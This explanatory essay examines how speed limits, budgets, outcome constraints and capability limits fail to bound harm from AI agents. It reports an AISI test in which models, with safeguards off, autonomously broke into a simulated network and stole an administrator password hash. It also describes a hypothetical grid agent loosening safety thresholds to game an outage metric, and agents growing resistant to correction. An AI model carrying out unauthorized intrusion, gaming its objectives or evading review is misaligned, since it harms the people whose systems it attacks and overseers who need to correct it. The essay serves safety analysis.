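Limiting a robot's speed partly limits its effects on the world. An arm with an effective mass of 12 kg moving at 0.25 m/s carries about 0.4 joules of kinetic energy, which limits the force of its initial impact. But the arm can also release energy stored elsewhere. If it nudges a 20 kg box off a shelf two meters high, the box lands with about 390 joules, roughly a thousand times as much.

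In software, a limit on an agent's spending does not bound the damage it can do. Deleting a folder costs a fraction of a cent whether the folder holds old drafts or a company's only backups.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put a price on a much more complicated kind of harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has strong security controls, and its builders did not deliberately add a way to break in.

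Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for the company's systems. They had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research part of the network. They worked without human help and devised new techniques.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
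|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

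- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the router's setup let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines.

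The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company with the public model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI notes that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on these results.

Even with these caveats, the test shows that a spending cap gives little protection against this kind of harm, because it mainly prevents waste and an efficient attack wastes very little. A $200 cap would have prevented the $47,000 invoice from the two looping agents, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have succeeded within it.

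### A fixed budget buys more each year

A fixed computation budget becomes less strict over time, because newer models accomplish more with the same resources. This doesn't happen with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, which allows the same kinetic energy next year as it does today.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so if the cost of a run stayed the same, a budget that paid for a one-hour task this year would pay for a ten-hour task next year.

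The time horizon doesn't measure cost. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses whether AI progress comes from spending more on each run. If runs also became ten times as expensive each year, a fixed budget would buy nothing extra.

Comparisons at a fixed token budget are better evidence. AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to compromise. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. That is nearly six times as many in 18 months, though the steps aren't equally hard.

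Token budgets and dollar budgets may become less restrictive at different rates. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones completed 22 steps using 100 million tokens and cost about $80, or $0.80 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens at about $2.30 per million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so a lower token cap would have limited spending less than the reduction in tokens suggests.

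The size of the trend is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test set contained few very long tasks. Estimates can also depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating.

The trend may not extend to every kind of work either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. In METR's update, staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A budget for open-ended research may therefore lose effectiveness more slowly. This doesn't help much in cybersecurity, where results such as a stolen password hash are easy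 to check.

Capability can also rise sharply from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who chose a budget by testing one model would need to retest the budget with the next.

### What outcome constraints miss

A limit on outcomes could cover both the falling box and the break-in, but only if somebody included them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with the objective of reducing the number of power outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Outages do fall, but the grid is now closer to a catastrophic blackout.

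The designers could forbid changes to the thresholds, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

A harm can also appear after the measurement ends. If the utility company reviews outages every three months, a blackout in the fourth month comes too late to count. Discounting has a similar effect without a fixed end date. Suppose an agent must keep its expected discounted cost below 25, with γ = 0.996. An accident that costs 1,000 at step 5,000 adds

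1,000 × 0.996⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000002

to the total, so the budget barely reflects it.

Finally, an agent can change internally before anything changes in the world. When GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the password hash, it had not yet deleted a file or leaked a document, so it had not broken a rule against damage, although an attacker with administrative control could do either at any time. A rule against unauthorized access would have prohibited the theft, but it would not cover an agent that has become less teachable and has not yet received a correction.

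### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that leaving something out of an agent's objective can make people arbitrarily worse off. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. Improving any attribute uses up a shared resource.

For a two-attribute example, suppose a warehouse's robots have 10 working hours a day. They spend d hours on deliveries and m hours clearing the aisles, so d + m ≤ 10. People value the result as

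U = log₂ d + log₂ m

Doubling the time for either activity adds one point, and halving it subtracts one. The robots' objective includes only deliveries.

| Hours of deliveries | Hours of clearing | Robots' objective | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.31 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.32 | −6.64 |

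At first, more deliveries also benefit people. After five hours, the loss from neglected aisles outweighs the gain. Spending the last six minutes of clearing time on deliveries instead adds almost nothing to deliveries but lowers the value to people without limit.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- People's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The resource limit is also continuous, and more of any attribute uses more of the resource.
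- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- The omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The objective never changes, and the agent eventually pushes it as high as possible.

In the example, the attributes are log₂ d and log₂ m, which can fall without limit. If someone guaranteed an hour of clearing each day, the robots would end at 3.17, which is worse than the starting value but not disastrous. If people valued the result as d + m instead, every full day would be worth 10, leaving out the aisles would not reduce that value, and the third condition would fail.

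The theorem describes the end point of optimization, so it doesn't rule out benefits along the way. It is about objectives, but it also matters for outcome constraints because a constraint protects only the outcomes it covers. A rule that limits only collisions would still let the robots neglect the aisles, unless blocked aisles caused enough collisions to break the rule.

Including too much in an objective can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can keep an agent from reaching its real goal. Suppose reaching that goal earns 100 but takes 100 steps each time, an average of 1 per step. If the objective also gives 5 per step for holding a useful tool, the agent earns more by holding the tool forever.

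### What a cap on the resource changes

A cap on total hours doesn't solve the warehouse problem. If the manager cuts the robots' day from 10 hours to 6, the robots will still spend nearly all 6 on deliveries and almost none on the aisles.

A cap on the hours spent on deliveries works better if the remaining hours go to clearing. With a cap of 5 hours, the value to people ends at 4.64, the best possible result, but with a cap of 9 hours it ends at 3.17, below the starting value. To choose a good cap, the manager needs some idea of how much the omitted attribute matters.

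The cap can also become less effective as the robots improve. Suppose each hour of deliveries leaves litter that takes 0.1 hours to clear. The litter from five hours of deliveries then takes up half an hour of the five hours available for clearing. If next year's robots deliver ten times as much per hour and leave ten times the litter, removing it takes all five hours, leaving no time for the rest of the aisles even though the robots have kept to the cap.

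Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider holding every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the objective is then a gain for people, but the agent needs unused resources to make one. If the robots have ten hours and spend 2 on deliveries and 6 on clearing the aisles, they can use the two idle hours for deliveries, but if they already spend 8 on clearing, they can't improve deliveries without taking time from the aisles. An agent would also need to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed, which is the problem that side-effect penalties try to solve.

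### Limiting thought or judging effects

These gaps have led some people to propose limiting how an agent thinks. They argue that a rule about effects treats the agent as a black box, so someone has to recognize each harmful plan. A rule about the planner can exclude a whole class of plans without anyone judging them individually. For example, a programmer can make a chess program's search skip every move that sacrifices the queen.

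For a more general agent, designers might limit the length of its plans, the number of abstract concepts the plans use, or how far their effects spread. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans with 20 steps but only 100,000 with five. Designers would need to understand only the algorithms that build the agent's model of the world and use it to plan, not everything the agent knows. Supporters expect all generally intelligent systems to share a few such algorithms. If so, a limit developed for one system would apply to others.

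Marklund and colleagues provide a mathematical argument for limiting capability. They ask how much information people must give an agent about their preferences before it can safely pursue a fixed objective at full capability. Under their assumptions,

information ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ ε)

Here V is the lowest acceptable value, and ε is slightly above the value expected from optimizing an objective unrelated to human preferences. D measures the difference between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The last term, p, is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. It matters because people have to specify alternatives in case a good outcome turns out to be impossible.

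With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a trillion, people have to supply at least 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes.

An agent with less information can still be useful if its capability is limited. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive amount of information, optimizing some objective to a limited degree does better than the best uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to its original behavior or by stopping training early. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists under its conditions, but doesn't give a way to find it.

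The large information requirement assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption, because human preferences are more regular than that. A person who objects to one crushed foot will object to others. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that p stays small if outcomes in the same group are about equally attainable. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "nobody gets hurt", p would be close to 1, and the bound would be only about 4 bits.

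A limit on the number of steps in a plan can miss a lot of activity, because one step can be "run this program", and the program may take a million steps. An agent limited to a certain number of concepts might pack more into each one. A limit on how far effects spread depends on the agent's predictions, so it is open to the same errors as an outcome constraint. Current language models learn to plan during training, so engineers can't simply add a rule to a separate planning module.

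The best argument for judging effects is that effects are what people care about. A rule against injury applies to any design, including those not yet invented. Judging effects also lets people benefit from methods they don't know. Marklund and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer, even though nobody could specify the right actions in advance.

Dangerous methods can be just as unfamiliar. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, so its engineers could not have given the models a complete list of forbidden plans, though they could still recognize the stolen password hash.

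The disagreement depends largely on whether people can detect harm in time to reverse it. Judging an agent by its effects is reasonable when a robot might put a box on the wrong shelf, because someone can move the box. It is much less safe when the first visible effect could be a national blackout.

### Combining internal limits with outcome checks

Designers can derive an internal limit from an outcome they want to prevent, then check the outcome to find errors in the model that connects the two. For example, the formula for a robot's maximum speed makes force proportional to speed. If engineers expect 140 N at 0.15 m/s but measure 175 N, they should lower the limit to 0.15 × 140/175 = 0.12 m/s.

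A similar method could set a software agent's budget. An operator could run the agent on a test network with a cap of, say, $40 and count how often it breaks in. Twelve runs without a break-in would be weak evidence, because at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such runs and up to $12,000. The operator would have to repeat the test for each new model, since no test of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy could have shown how much its successors would need to spend.

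Different constraints need different checks, because each leaves different harms uncovered even when the agent complies perfectly.

| Constraint | Harm that can remain | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or force limit | A slow arm pushes a heavy box off a shelf | Reports of injuries and close calls |
| Budget | A cheap cyberattack or one destructive command | Access logs, and tests of what the budget buys |
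| Floor on "assistant-like" activations | Dangerous advice in a calm, helpful tone | Review of the model's answers |
| Gate on self-modification | Damage that needs no new abilities | Tests of the agent's effects |
| List of forbidden outcomes | An effect nobody listed | Complaints from the people affected |
| General side-effect penalty | Suffering that leaves people's options intact | Complaints from the people affected |
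| Outcome limit with a short horizon | Damage that appears later | Inspection of equipment and safety margins |
| Outcome limit on visible damage | Stolen passwords, or lost sensitivity to correction | Inspection of the agent's memory, and trial corrections |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how a limit on how fast an agent changes the world can work with regular human review. In their model, people look at the world at fixed intervals and either revise the objective or switch the agent off. Small improvements in the objective also benefit people if the objective includes the attributes they currently care about most and the agent trades attributes efficiently, without destroying resources for no gain. The agent therefore has to change the world slowly enough that people can respond before the objective stops being a good guide.

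Suppose the warehouse robots move half an hour a day from clearing to deliveries, and the manager reviews the split every two days and stops the move once deliveries take at least five hours. The robots can overshoot by at most one hour, which leaves at least four hours for clearing and a value of 4.58. If they could move five hours a day, they might take all the clearing time between two reviews. A faster agent needs a stricter limit on its rate of change or more frequent reviews.

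Under further assumptions, combining regular review with a ban on changing omitted attributes leads to the best possible outcome for people. But the agent must not interfere with the reviews, and the reviewers must recognize which attributes matter. If nobody has noticed that clear aisles matter, neither the speed limit nor the review will cover them. People who work near the robots can report a problem that nobody listed, though often only after it has started to cause harm. When the first harm would be irreversible, designers have to set the internal limit with enough margin for errors in their model.
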